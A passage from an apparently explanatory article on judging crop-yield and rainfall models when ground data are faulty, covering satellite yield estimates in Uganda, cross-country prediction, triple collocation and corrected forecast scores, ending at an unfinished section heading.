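The researchers had three fairly cloud-free Sentinel-2 images from the season and based their yield estimates on the last two, taken on 30 May and 19 June. They calculated a vegetation index from each that tracks chlorophyll and is less sensitive to haze than more common indices. They fitted a straight-line relationship between the index and yield, using only single-crop plots of at least 0.1 hectares. On smaller plots, most satellite pixels also cover part of a neighbouring field.

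This model explained 58% of the variation in full-harvest yields when calibrated on full harvests, and 54% when calibrated on crop cuts. But the version calibrated on crop cuts explained only 28% of the variation in the crop cuts themselves, so an evaluator who had only crop cuts would have concluded that the model explained about half as much of the variation in yields as it did.

Random error in the crop cuts is enough to explain the difference. Write y for the true yield, z for the measured one, f for the model's estimate and r² for a squared correlation. If the error in z is unrelated to both y and f, then

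r²(f, z) = r²(f, y) × r²(y, z)

On these larger plots, the crop cuts explained 47% of the variation in the full harvests. If the full harvest is taken as the true yield, the model's expected score against the crop cuts is 0.54 × 0.47, or about 0.25, close to the 0.28 observed. Even a perfect model would have scored only about 0.47 against the crop cuts, and almost zero against the full set of farmers' reports. A low correlation with survey data may therefore be due to errors in the survey.

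The satellite model also explained slightly more of the variation in full harvests than the crop cuts did, 54% against 47%, but this result comes from a few dozen plots at most. Removing one very productive field reduced the share explained by the version calibrated on full harvests to 43%.

A third version used no ground data. The researchers ran a crop growth model with local weather and many combinations of sowing date, planting density and fertiliser. The model gave the yield and leaf nitrogen of each simulated field, and a published formula converted the nitrogen into the vegetation index. The researchers fitted the relationship between index and yield to these simulated fields and applied it to the real images.

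This version also explained 54% of the variation in full harvests, but its estimates were about 1 t/ha too high because none of the simulated fields yielded as little as the worst real ones. Such an offset doesn't affect the squared correlation, which measures only whether the estimates rise and fall with the true yields. The model could therefore help an adviser find the weaker fields in a district. But full harvests on the single-crop plots averaged only 0.84 t/ha, so a government using the model to decide how much maize to import would expect more than twice the actual harvest.

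These results also leave out most of the plots, because 339 of the 463 had another crop growing among the maize. On the larger of these mixed plots, the correlation between satellite estimates and full maize harvests was 0.48 with beans or groundnuts, 0.35 with cassava, and 0.06 with both cassava and legumes. The satellite records light from all the plants together, and mature cassava can stand taller than maize. The surveyors weighed only the maize, so even the full harvest does not measure everything these plots produced.

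### What a model learns from bad labels

Random errors in training labels do limited damage, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out when a model is fitted to many fields. This is why calibrating on crop cuts worked almost as well as calibrating on full harvests in Uganda. Lobell and colleagues also found that calibrating on ten fields worked nearly as well as calibrating on 25. Calibrating on farmers' reports produced large errors, because farmers overestimated their yields and the model learned to do the same.

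*Field Data Collection Methods Strongly Affect Satellite-Based Crop Yield Estimation* reports a 2019 experiment in Ethiopia in which researchers measured 196 maize fields by seven methods and then harvested them completely. Models trained on crop cuts were about as accurate as models trained on full harvests. Models trained on farmers' estimates were hardly better than using no satellite data, and using many more of these estimates did not make up for their poor quality.

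Crop cuts can still have errors that do not cancel out. *How accurate are yield estimates from crop cuts?* compared methods on 237 Ethiopian maize plots and found that accuracy differed widely between ways of making the cut, and that no method had purely random errors. The multiplication rule above fails if these errors are correlated with the model's. For instance, if the crop cuts are too high on the same fields as the satellite estimates, the model will score better than the rule implies.

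There is also no standard correction for farmers' reports. According to the World Bank, farmers also overreported sorghum harvests in Mali, with the worst errors on smaller plots there and in Uganda. For Nigeria, however, *Drivers of transformation of the maize sector in Nigeria* gives average yields from crop cuts on more than 3,000 plots, which were considerably higher than the yields farmers recalled. De Groote and Traoré (2005) cite an earlier World Bank study in five African countries that found farmers' production estimates accurate. Some farmers probably know their harvests well, as Lobell and colleagues suggest of the more commercial maize growers in western Kenya, whose reports agreed better with satellite estimates. An evaluator therefore has to check the reports in each place against crop cuts or full harvests.

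Biased yield reports are especially misleading when they are also predictable. In Uganda, the researchers tried to explain yields on single-crop plots using plot size, soil, fertiliser, labour and household characteristics. After adjusting for the number of variables, these explained 19% of the variation in farmers' reports but only 5% of the variation in crop cuts. Plot size was the main reason for the difference. Halving plot size was associated with an increase of about 1.3 t/ha in the reported yield, but less than 0.1 t/ha in the crop cut. Development economists have long debated why small farms seem to produce more per hectare, and Lobell and colleagues think the pattern may come from errors in the reports.

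An AI model trained on such a survey would learn that tiny plots have huge yields. It would still score fairly well when tested on other farmers' reports from the same survey. Holding out more reports for testing would not reveal the error, because they have the same bias.

### Predicting a country left out of training

Many countries have hardly any yield measurements from fields, so developers hope to train a model in one country and use it in another. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* tests this with 6,404 maize yields from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania between 2017 and 2022. One test holds out a random 20% of the data at a time, so the model always trains on all five countries. In the other, the model trains on four countries and predicts yields in the remaining one.

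The study also compares three sets of inputs. The first combines rainfall statistics with satellite measurements of ten bands of light and four vegetation indices. The other two are embeddings, which are lists of 768 numbers that summarise an image. One comes from Prithvi-EO, which IBM and NASA trained on satellite images, and the other from ViT-Base, which was trained on everyday photographs. Both are foundation models, large pretrained models that developers can reuse for many tasks. The hope was that Prithvi-EO had learned features of farmland that are common to different countries.

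The study scores predictions with this version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the yields in the test. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always predicting that average scores 0. Unlike a squared correlation, this score penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall, so it can be negative. The table gives the best result for each set of inputs, with the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in tonnes per hectare. The last row, derived from the country averages and spreads in the study, gives the score from predicting each country's own average in the random test and the average of the other four countries in the country test.

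| Inputs | Random test: R² | RMSE | Unseen country: R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands, indices and rainfall | 0.29 | 1.54 | −0.07 | 1.89 |
| Prithvi-EO embeddings | 0.30 | 1.53 | −0.03 | 1.85 |
| ViT-Base embeddings | 0.22 | 1.61 | −0.04 | 1.86 |
| Averages only, no images | 0.27 | 1.56 | −0.14 | 1.95 |

Even the random test is less encouraging than it looks. The best model reached an R² of 0.30, but a model that used only the country to predict yield could reach 0.27, because average yields range from 1.26 t/ha in Nigeria to 3.99 t/ha in Rwanda. The models may be slightly better than this comparison suggests, because they predicted the logarithm of yield, and converting back tends to give values that are too low on average. Still, most of the score could come from differences between countries, which don't help distinguish good fields from bad ones within a country.

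In a country it had not been trained on, the best model's error was about 5% smaller than the error from using the other countries' average yield. The images therefore helped, but far too little to guide decisions about where to send food aid. Rwanda was the hardest country to predict because its recorded yields are much higher than the other countries'. A check for unfamiliar images could miss this difference.

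Prithvi-EO's embeddings added almost nothing. Their lead over the ordinary measurements was 0.01 in the random test and 0.04 in the country test, while scores varied by 0.3 to 0.7 from one country to another. The test was also hard for Prithvi-EO, which is designed to follow a field through a series of images but received only one composite image per season and was not retrained on African farms. It might do better with a full series and some local training.

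For four of the five countries, the study's labels are yields for individual fields with GPS positions, taken from household surveys and agricultural trials. For Nigeria, they are official statistics from Lee and colleagues' HarvestStat Africa dataset, which reports yields there by state. The study assigned each state's yield to the state's centre, so the model had to match a statewide average with an image of a few square kilometres that might show a forest or a town. There are also 955 maize yields for Nigeria, although 36 states and a capital territory, with at most two seasons a year, could supply no more than 444 in six years. The study does not explain the difference.

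Models using the ordinary measurements still failed on unseen countries when Nigeria was excluded, with R² between −0.14 and −0.28, so Nigeria's labels are not the main cause. The study attributes the failure to real differences in yield between countries, which satellite images cannot fully reveal because they do not show seed varieties or fertiliser. But some of the differences may come from how people measured the yields. Nigeria's official figures in HarvestStat Africa come from its agricultural extension service, and yields from the Nigerian crop cuts were considerably higher than both that service's figures and farmers' recall. A model that predicted higher yields for Nigeria than the official figures could be marked wrong even if its predictions were closer to the true yields.

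### Sierra Leone's 25 harvests

National statistics can leave an evaluator with very few numbers. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings?* uses Sierra Leone's 25 annual national rice yields from 2000 to 2024, only 14 of which are official figures. Many of the others are estimates, including those for 2022 to 2024, which come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). A 2023 national survey covered 5,200 farming households, but the study's author could not obtain the data.

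An early version of the study reached an R² of 0.96. One of the model's inputs was the national yield of all cereals, which in Sierra Leone is almost entirely rice, so this input was nearly the same as the yield being predicted. The model also used other crop figures from the same year, which no forecaster would have before the harvest. The study split the years at random, so averages of neighbouring years leaked information from test years into training.

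The final version predicts each year using only data from earlier years, starting with 2018, which gives seven test years. The minimum standard is persistence, a forecast that this year's yield will equal last year's. Persistence had an RMSE of 428 kg/ha. Every model that used only past crop statistics did worse, at 468 to 536. The best model used rainfall and temperature instead and got 284, a third less than persistence. Adding the crop statistics to that model raised its error to 458, because the 35 extra inputs led it to fit chance patterns in so few years of data.

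The weather model's improvement over persistence depends on two years, 2019 and 2023. In 2018 the yield collapsed to 786 kg/ha, which the study attributes to institutional rather than climatic causes. The weather model overestimated that yield by 606 kg/ha, while persistence missed by 364. The yield recovered in 2019, and persistence, which carried the 2018 yield forward, missed by 789 kg/ha, compared with 171 for the weather model. In 2023 persistence missed by 601 kg/ha and the weather model by 33. Across the other four years, the published totals imply nearly equal RMSEs of about 205 kg/ha for the weather model and 203 for persistence.

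The 2023 success has a further weakness, because the yield for that year is an FAO estimate. The model came within 33 kg/ha of that estimate, but the estimate itself may be off by more than that. Four weather-based models beat persistence, which is some evidence that rainfall helps predict the harvest. But there are only seven test years, and the yields for three of them are estimates, so it is too early to say how much rainfall helps.

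## Estimating errors from three sources and correcting scores

In Uganda, researchers could tell how inaccurate the farmers' reports were because they had also weighed some whole harvests. Most of Africa has no equivalent check for daily rainfall. But several flawed estimates of that rainfall exist, and if their errors are unrelated, an evaluator can work out the size of each one's errors from how closely the estimates agree. The usual method, triple collocation, needs three sources and no ground truth. It can help an evaluator choose reference data, and error estimates like these can also be used to correct a forecast's score when the reference data are faulty.

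### How triple collocation works

If a satellite product and a reanalysis differ by 5 mm on a typical day, either or both could be wrong. A third source helps to identify which, because a source with large errors agrees poorly with both of the others.

McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, start from a simple model of each source:

xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢy + eᵢ

y is the true rainfall on a given day, and xᵢ is the value from source i. The constant aᵢ allows for a source that is always too wet or too dry, and bᵢ allows for one that exaggerates or flattens the differences between days. The remaining term, eᵢ, is random error.

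The covariance of two series measures how far they rise and fall together. A series' covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how much it fluctuates. Write Qᵢⱼ for the covariance of sources i and j, V for the variance of the true rainfall and σᵢ² for the variance of the random error eᵢ. If the errors are unrelated to the rainfall and to one another, only the rain itself makes two sources rise and fall together:

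Q₁₂ = b₁b₂V, Q₁₃ = b₁b₃V, Q₂₃ = b₂b₃V

Each source's own variance also includes its random error, so Q₁₁ = b₁²V + σ₁², and likewise for the other two.

An evaluator can compute all six Qs from the data, but there are seven unknowns: three bs, three error variances and V. McColl and colleagues therefore don't solve for b₁ and V separately. They need only b₁²V, the part of source 1's variance that comes from real rain, and the three covariances supply it:

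Q₁₂Q₁₃ / Q₂₃ = b₁²V

Subtracting this from the source's total variance leaves its error variance:

σ₁² = Q₁₁ − Q₁₂Q₁₃ / Q₂₃

σ₂² = Q₂₂ − Q₁₂Q₂₃ / Q₁₃

σ₃² = Q₃₃ − Q₁₃Q₂₃ / Q₁₂

Dividing by the total variance instead gives the squared correlation between the source and the unknown truth:

ρ₁² = Q₁₂Q₁₃ / (Q₁₁Q₂₃)

McColl and colleagues added this correlation to the older method, which estimated only the error variances. The correlation makes sources easier to compare, because a product that halves every rainfall total also halves its random errors without becoming more informative.

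Suppose the true rainfall has a variance of 4, every b is 1, and the three sources have independent errors with variances of 1, 2 and 4. Then Q₁₁ is 5, Q₂₂ is 6, Q₃₃ is 8, and all three covariances are 4. The formula correctly gives σ₁² = 5 − (4 × 4)/4 = 1, and error variances of 2 and 4 for the other two sources. The sources' squared correlations with the true rainfall are 0.8, 0.67 and 0.5.

The method relies on several assumptions:

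- A straight line relates each source to the true rainfall. A product that is accurate in drizzle but levels off in downpours breaks this assumption. According to *Nonparametric triple collocation*, the full problem has no unique solution without such a model.
- Random errors average zero and do not rise or fall with the true rainfall.
- The relationship and the typical size of the errors stay the same throughout the record. Rainfall often breaks this assumption, because errors tend to be larger in the wet season.
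- The three sources' errors are unrelated to one another.
- All three describe the same area and period. Two coarse grids both smooth out a local storm that a gauge records in full, so compared with the rain at the gauge, both are wrong in the same way. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) expects some related errors in any triplet for this reason, since three sources rarely have the same resolution.
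- The record is long enough. McColl and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 500 matched readings, and warn that a few outliers can change the covariances a great deal.

Even when all of this holds, triple collocation cannot detect a constant bias, because adding 3 mm to every day's total leaves the covariances unchanged. An evaluator who needs a season's total rainfall must find it another way.

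### When two sources share an error

Shared error is error that two sources have in common, so they agree while both are wrong. For example, two satellite products based on the same infrared image may both show rain under a cold cloud that produced none. Triple collocation then treats this false rain as real.

If the errors of sources 2 and 3 in the example above have a covariance of 2, only Q₂₃ changes, from 4 to 6.

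| Source | True error variance | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 2 and 3 share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Source 1 has the smallest errors and is the only independent source, but it now looks the worst, while source 2 looks perfect. A much weaker correlation between the errors of sources 2 and 3 would be enough to mislead an evaluator, because source 2 appears more accurate than source 1 once the covariance of those errors passes about 0.53, a correlation of only 0.19.

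Shared errors are hard to detect from the calculation. It solves six equations for six unknowns, so the result always fits the data exactly and no equation is left over to test the assumptions. A very large shared error can produce a negative error variance, which is impossible, but so can a small sample. An error common to all three sources cannot be detected at all, because the method treats the true rainfall plus the common error as the truth and estimates only each source's additional errors.

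One partial check is to replace a source and see whether the estimates for the other two change. McColl and colleagues did this for ocean winds, combining buoys and a weather model with three satellite products in turn. The estimates for the buoys and the model should have stayed the same, but they shifted slightly, by more than chance could explain with 32,000 to 77,000 matched readings in each comparison. McColl and colleagues suspect small violations of the assumptions, or imperfect corrections for differences in resolution.

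### A test with American rain gauges

In *An assessment of the performance of global rainfall estimates without ground-based observations*, Massari, Crow and Brocca (2017) tested triple collocation in the United States, which has a dense network of rain gauges to check the method against. They used daily rainfall from 2007 to 2012 on a one-degree grid (roughly 100 km). One source was ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5. Two were satellite products, 3B42RT and CMORPH, which combine microwave and infrared measurements from largely the same instruments.

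The fourth source, SM2RAIN, estimates rain from the soil. A satellite radar measures how wet the top few centimetres are, and the algorithm calculates how much rain would explain the change since the previous measurement:

rain = 62 × (daily rise in saturation) + 3.7 × (saturation)

Rain is in millimetres per day, and saturation runs from 0 for dry soil to 1 for soil that can hold no more water. The last term accounts for water that drains away. If saturation rises from 0.3 to 0.4 in a day, the estimated rain is 6.2 mm for the rise plus about 1.3 mm for drainage, or 7.5 mm in total. Massari and colleagues used the same constants everywhere instead of tuning them to another rainfall product. This made SM2RAIN less accurate but helped keep its errors independent.

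The table shows each source's average correlation with the gauges, then the estimates from three triplets that contain no gauge data. The percentages are the share of grid cells where triple collocation gave the source the same rank in its triplet (best, middle or worst) as the gauges did.

| Comparison | ERA-Interim | SM2RAIN | 3B42RT | CMORPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with gauges | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
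| Triplet with SM2RAIN and 3B42RT | 0.79 (80%) | 0.57 (72%) | 0.57 (81%) | – |
| Triplet with SM2RAIN and CMORPH | 0.73 (65%) | 0.63 (65%) | – | 0.58 (74%) |
| Triplet with both satellite products | 0.43 (6%) | – | 0.68 (10%) | 0.76 (41%) |

In the triplets with SM2RAIN, the method ranked the sources correctly in 65 to 81% of cells, compared with about a third for guessing. When the triplet included both satellite products, the reanalysis fell from best to worst in the ranking. Its estimated correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.68 when calculated against the gauges, and its rank was correct in only 6% of cells. Massari and colleagues attribute this to errors that the satellite products share, and the worked example shows the same pattern.

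The 0.43 may be a misprint. Massari and colleagues tried two error models, and their table gives this triplet the same three correlations under both, although every other triplet's results differ. In triple collocation, multiplying two sources' estimated correlations with the truth gives their correlation with each other, so the product should not depend on the third source. For ERA-Interim and 3B42RT, it is 0.45 when the third source is SM2RAIN or the gauges, but 0.29 when it is CMORPH. Averaging over many cells could explain a small difference, but probably not one this large. Even if the figure is wrong, the failure is real, because the reanalysis got the wrong rank in nearly every cell under both error models.

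In the faulty triplet, the estimates for the reanalysis were too low, but they varied across the country almost exactly as its correlations with the gauges did, with a spatial correlation of 0.96. A map of the results would therefore not have exposed the problem. An evaluator who saw the reanalysis do better where experts expected it to might well have trusted the ranking.

Most of the estimates from the SM2RAIN triplets are higher than the correlations with gauges, as expected, because the gauge data also have errors. In triplets that included the gauges, the gauges' estimated correlation with the truth was 0.87 or 0.91. If ERA-Interim's correlation with the truth is 0.79, and the gauges' is 0.87, the correlation between the two should be about 0.79 × 0.87 = 0.69, close to the 0.68 observed.

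The second error model assumed that errors multiply the rainfall instead of adding to it, which is often thought more realistic. This model uses the logarithm of rainfall, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers had to drop the dry days, about 80% of the record. In the SM2RAIN triplets, the share of cells ranked correctly fell in five of six cases, possibly because so few days were left.

Massari and colleagues then applied the SM2RAIN triplets worldwide. ERA-Interim did relatively poorly in central and northern Africa, and the satellite products did relatively well in southern and central Africa. For ERA-Interim and SM2RAIN, the African results partly disagree with an earlier comparison against gauges, which Massari and colleagues attribute to the small number of gauges there. They may be right, but that would leave too few gauges to check either the method or its assumptions.

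The method works especially poorly in tropical forests such as those of the Congo Basin, where the soil is often saturated and further rain hardly changes its moisture. SM2RAIN estimates rainfall from changes in soil moisture, so its covariances with the other sources come close to zero there. The formulas divide by covariances, which makes the error estimates unstable. Chen, Crow and colleagues, in *Enhanced Large-Scale Validation of Satellite-Based Land Rainfall Products*, use the method only in grid cells where all three sources are significantly correlated.

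### Merging sources, and versions with two or four

Error estimates can also help combine sources into a better one. Dong, Lei and Wei (2020), in *Triple Collocation Based Multi-Source Precipitation Merging*, averaged three rainfall products over Europe, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated error variance. The merged product had a median correlation of 0.71 with gauges, compared with 0.68 for the best single product.

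Shared error can make a merged estimate worse than the best single source. In the worked example, the correct error variances give weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the merged estimate has an error variance of 0.57, lower than that of any single source. When shared error distorts the variance estimates, source 2 gets all the weight, and the merged estimate has an error variance of 2, twice that of source 1.

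If only two sources exist, an analyst can use the previous day's value from one of them as the third. The formulas still work if conditions persist from one day to the next and the source's errors do not. Soil moisture changes slowly enough to suit this approach. Daily rainfall is less persistent, and a fault in a gauge can last for weeks. The method would then count the lasting error as rain and overstate the gauge's accuracy.

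With a fourth source, an analyst can estimate one shared error if they know which two sources share it. Suppose the fourth source in the example has independent errors, so its covariance with each of the others is 4. The part of Q₂₃ that comes from rain is then Q₁₂Q₃₄/Q₁₄ = 4. Since Q₂₃ is 6, the remaining 2 must be shared error, and the method again gives the correct error variance for every source. But if sources 1 and 4 also shared an error, with a covariance of 1, the method would estimate source 1's error variance as 0 instead of 1. Four sources provide one extra equation as a check, but it would still hold in this case and so wouldn't reveal the second shared error. Vogelzang and Stoffelen, in *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds*, extend the method to any number of sources and include errors from differences in resolution.

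Real datasets can easily include more than one pair of sources with linked errors. Chen and colleagues evaluated a European satellite rainfall product alongside ERA5, SM2RAIN and gauges. The developers of that version of SM2RAIN had tuned it to ERA5, and ERA5 may use some of the same microwave measurements as the satellite product. Both pairs may therefore have linked errors, but a four-source analysis can allow for only one such pair at a time.

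*Enhancing Rainfall Estimates in East Africa by Integrating TAHMO Ground Data* (Hoogelander, Hut and colleagues, 2025) removed one of these links by tuning SM2RAIN to 110 stations of the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory instead of ERA5. The team then merged SM2RAIN with ERA5, IMERG and CHIRPS over Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda, using a four-source analysis to set the weights in each grid cell. In the best version, IMERG contributed most and SM2RAIN least, and the merged product beat the individual products on most measures when checked against the stations. However, the team also used the stations to find which of several assumptions about shared errors worked best, and an analyst in a region without stations could not do this.

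### Using a forecast as one of the sources

An evaluator could also use an AI forecast as one of the three sources, with SM2RAIN and a satellite product as the other two. Triple collocation would then estimate how well the forecast correlates with the true rainfall, even in a region without gauges. But the forecast must not share errors with the other sources. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, and Google used IMERG to train WeatherNext 3, so neither forecast belongs in a triplet with its training data.

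Two AI models should not be in the same triplet either, because their errors are likely to be correlated. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) splits the errors of ten AI weather models into a part shared by all ten and a part specific to each. The shared part made up about half of the error variance one day ahead and 59% at 15 days. Some of this is an artefact of averaging, since ten models with unrelated errors would still appear to share 10%. With that removed, the average correlation between two models' errors is about 0.44 at one day and 0.54 at 15 days. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.19 was enough to make the wrong source look best.

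The study attributes the shared part of the errors to limits on how predictable the atmosphere is. It measured errors against ERA5, so the shared part excludes mistakes that the models learned from ERA5. The models' errors would probably have even more in common if they were measured against the actual weather.

Even a suitable triplet gives the evaluator only a correlation for a single-number forecast. That correlation cannot show whether rain follows a 70% forecast 70% of the time. To judge probabilities, the evaluator has to score them against recorded outcomes, which also contain errors.

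### How a faulty gauge rewards the wrong forecast

Statisticians call scores such as the CRPS proper because forecasters score best on average by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is also proper and is common for yes-or-no events such as rain. It is (f − z)², where f is the forecast probability of rain and z is 1 if the gauge recorded rain and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

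This guarantee concerns the probabilities of whatever the evaluator scores against. If the observations contain errors, proper scores reward good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth, as Ferro (2017) explains in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*. Yet evaluators often judge seasonal forecasts against a reanalysis as though it had no errors, according to Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023) in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*.

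Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.4 every day, but the gauge misses half of the rainy days and records rain on 20% of days. One model always forecasts 0.4, which is correct, and another always forecasts 0.2. On the gauge data, the correct model's average score is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.20. The table lists the remaining scores.

| Forecast | Brier score on gauge data | Brier score on the truth |
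|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The wrong model scores better against the gauge data. If the weather service then repairs the gauge, the correct model's score worsens from 0.20 to 0.24, although its forecasts have not changed. Ferro warns that changes in observation quality can hide changes in forecast quality. This could easily happen in countries that are replacing their old stations.

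When an ensemble forecasts an amount, random observation errors make scores favor too wide a spread. If the true temperature varies around the forecast with a variance of 4, and the thermometer adds errors with a variance of 2, the readings have a variance of 6. An ensemble with a variance of 4 expresses the uncertainty correctly, but one with a variance of 6 gets the better score. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) shows that a perfect forecast looks overconfident against such data. Widening the ensemble in response would make it less useful. Single-number forecasts scored by squared error are less affected, because random errors that average zero and are unrelated to the forecasts add the same expected amount to every forecast's score. The ranking therefore stays the same on average.

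### Correcting the score

Ferro's solution is a corrected score whose average over the possible observation errors equals the score on the truth. For the Brier score, let m be the chance that the gauge misses rain and a the chance that it records rain on a dry day. The corrected score s(f, z) then has to meet one condition on days when it rains and another on days when it does not:

(1 − m) s(f, 1) + m s(f, 0) = (1 − f)²

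a s(f, 1) + (1 − a) s(f, 0) = f²

Solving the two equations gives:

s(f, 1) = [(1 − a)(1 − f)² − m f²] / (1 − m − a)

s(f, 0) = [(1 − m) f² − a (1 − f)²] / (1 − m − a)

In the example, m is 0.5 and a is 0, so a recorded rainy day scores 2(1 − f)² − f² and a recorded dry day scores f². Each recorded rainy day stands for two real ones, because the gauge missed another. The formula counts the rainy-day penalty twice and subtracts the dry-day penalty that the missed day wrongly received. The model that forecasts 0.4 gets 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.24, and the one that forecasts 0.2 gets 0.2 × 1.24 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.28, which are the scores they would get against the true weather.

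The correction makes the scores noisier. If the days are independent, the expected difference between the two models reaches twice its standard error after about 96 days with true outcomes and about 256 days with corrected gauge data. As m + a approaches 1, the gauge record contains less information about the rain, and the number of days needed grows without limit.

Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, propose a less noisy alternative. They score the forecast against each outcome that could have occurred, then average the scores, weighting each by the probability of that outcome given the record. In the example, every day recorded as rainy was rainy, but a quarter of the days recorded as dry were rainy too. The models again score 0.24 and 0.28, and about 36 days are enough to distinguish them.

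Thirty-six days of faulty data can be more informative than 96 days of true outcomes because the evaluator also assumes how often it rains. To calculate that a quarter of the recorded dry days were rainy, the evaluator must already know that it rains on 40% of days, which is what the two models in this example disagree about. That assumption is reasonable where a long, reliable record supplies the climatology, but many new African stations have no such record.

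A third approach, which Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) discuss in *Properization*, adds the observation error to the forecast before scoring it. If a gauge misses rain half the time it falls, a forecast of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.1. On the gauge data, these adjusted forecasts score 0.16 and 0.17, so the correct model, which forecast 0.4, gets the lower and therefore better score. But the scores still measure how well the models predict the gauge's readings, and they would change if somebody repaired the gauge.

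### Where the error rates come from

All these corrections need the gauge's error rates, which can't be estimated from its own record alone. If a gauge records rain on 20% of days, it could be a perfect gauge in a dry place or one that misses half the rainy days in a wetter place. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which deals with tornado sightings and pilots' reports of ice, takes the rates from more reliable "gold standard" data or from expert opinion. A weather service could install a well-maintained second rain gauge beside the first for a season or two and count the misses. It could then use those rates for similar gauges elsewhere, if they are maintained as well as the first.

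Correcting scores with the wrong error rate can still rank the wrong model first. If the evaluator assumes that the gauge misses a quarter of rainy days when it really misses half, the other model scores better than the correct one, at 0.200 against 0.213. The correct model scores better only if the assumed rate is above one third. A developer whose model forecasts a lot of rain would therefore benefit from arguing that gauges miss many rainy days, so evaluators should set the error rates before they see the scores.

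Triple collocation can estimate the error variance for rainfall amounts. In the worked example, source 2 has an error variance of 2, so an evaluator who uses it as reference data should subtract 2 from a forecast's mean squared error. With the shared error, however, triple collocation estimates that variance as 0, and the evaluator would subtract nothing. Hoogelander and colleagues correct their merged product using a version for rain or no rain, which also depends on independent errors.

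The corrections also assume that, for a given true outcome, errors in the reference data are unrelated to the forecast. Suppose widespread rain falls on 20% of days and local storms on another 20%. The reference data include all the widespread rain but none of the storms, so they miss half of the rainy days. One model forecasts every rainy day correctly, with complete certainty. Another was trained on the reference data and forecasts only the widespread rain. Before correction, the perfect model has a Brier score of 0.20 and the faulty one 0, where lower is better. Correcting for a miss rate of one half changes the scores to 0 and −0.20, so the faulty model still scores better by the same margin. An evaluator would notice the problem here because a true Brier score cannot be negative, but a milder case might look normal. Using a separate miss rate for storms would not help, because reference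 data that never include storms contain no information about them.

Something similar may happen with real forecasts. Workshop slides published by ECMWF (2007) describe wind forecasts whose error was smaller when measured against an analysis than against observations, even after a correction for observation error. According to the slides, the observation error may have been underestimated, or the analysis errors may have been correlated with the forecast errors.

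## Testing calibration and uncertainty with few observations

Correcting a score for faulty gauges helps an evaluator rank two models, but it doesn't show a farmer whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The usual calibration tests are simple, but they need many outcomes, and errors in the recorded outcomes can reverse their results.

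### Four standard tests

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event followed. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If rain followed 55% of the 70% forecasts and 45% of the 30% forecasts, the model was overconfident. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) point out in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* that a small ensemble can produce this pattern even when its members are realistic, because chance has a large effect on how many of them show rain.

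For quantities such as temperature, evaluators often use a rank histogram. They sort the ensemble's members from lowest to highest and record where the actual value falls among them. A 49-member ensemble gives 50 possible positions, and the actual value should land in each about 2% of the time. If it lands too often at the two ends, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is too narrow. A dome-shaped histogram means the ensemble is too wide, and a sloped one means it is too high or too low on average.

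A third test compares the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of its members) with the error of its average. In a well-calibrated ensemble of n members, the mean squared error should be (n + 1)/n times the average variance of the members, so with 50 members the two are almost equal. A ratio of spread to error below 1 suggests overconfidence. But the ratio can be 1 over all forecasts when the spread is too small in some and too large in others. Suppose the spread is 1°C on half the days and 2.6°C on the other half, and the typical error is always 2°C. The average variance and the mean squared error are both about 4, yet the ensemble is overconfident on half the days and underconfident on the rest. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents a generative weather model, therefore groups grid points by their spread and compares spread with error within each group.

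The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures both calibration and how informative the forecasts are. If F(z) is the forecast probability that rainfall is z or less, the CRPS is the squared difference between F(z) and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual rainfall, integrated over all z. If a forecast gives equal chances to 0 mm and 10 mm, F is 0.5 between them, so the score is 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 mm whichever amount falls. A forecast of exactly 10 mm scores 0 mm if 10 mm falls and 10 mm if none does. If the two outcomes are equally likely, its average score is 5 mm.

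Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split the average CRPS into three parts:

CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of climatology, a forecast that always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is how much better than climatology the model would score if its probabilities were recalibrated. Miscalibration is how much worse the raw model scores than the recalibrated one. For example, if climatology scores 0.12 mm per hour, the raw model 0.11 and the recalibrated model 0.10, discrimination is 0.02 and miscalibration is 0.01. The model then loses half of its possible improvement over climatology to miscalibration, which a weather service could fix by recalibrating the probabilities, without a better model.

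An ensemble can pass several of these tests and still mislead people about extremes. Dirkson and Buehner simulated 100,000 forecasts from an ensemble whose members had four times the variance of the actual values. The average ensemble variance and the mean squared error were both about 0.7, and the rank histogram was flat. When the ensemble predicted something unusual, the actual value was usually closer to normal, but these errors cancelled out over all the forecasts. The reliability diagram revealed the problem because the ensemble forecast extreme events far too often. Dirkson and Buehner recommend also checking whether the forecasts vary as much as the weather does, which requires a record long enough to measure the weather's variation.

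### How many outcomes a test needs

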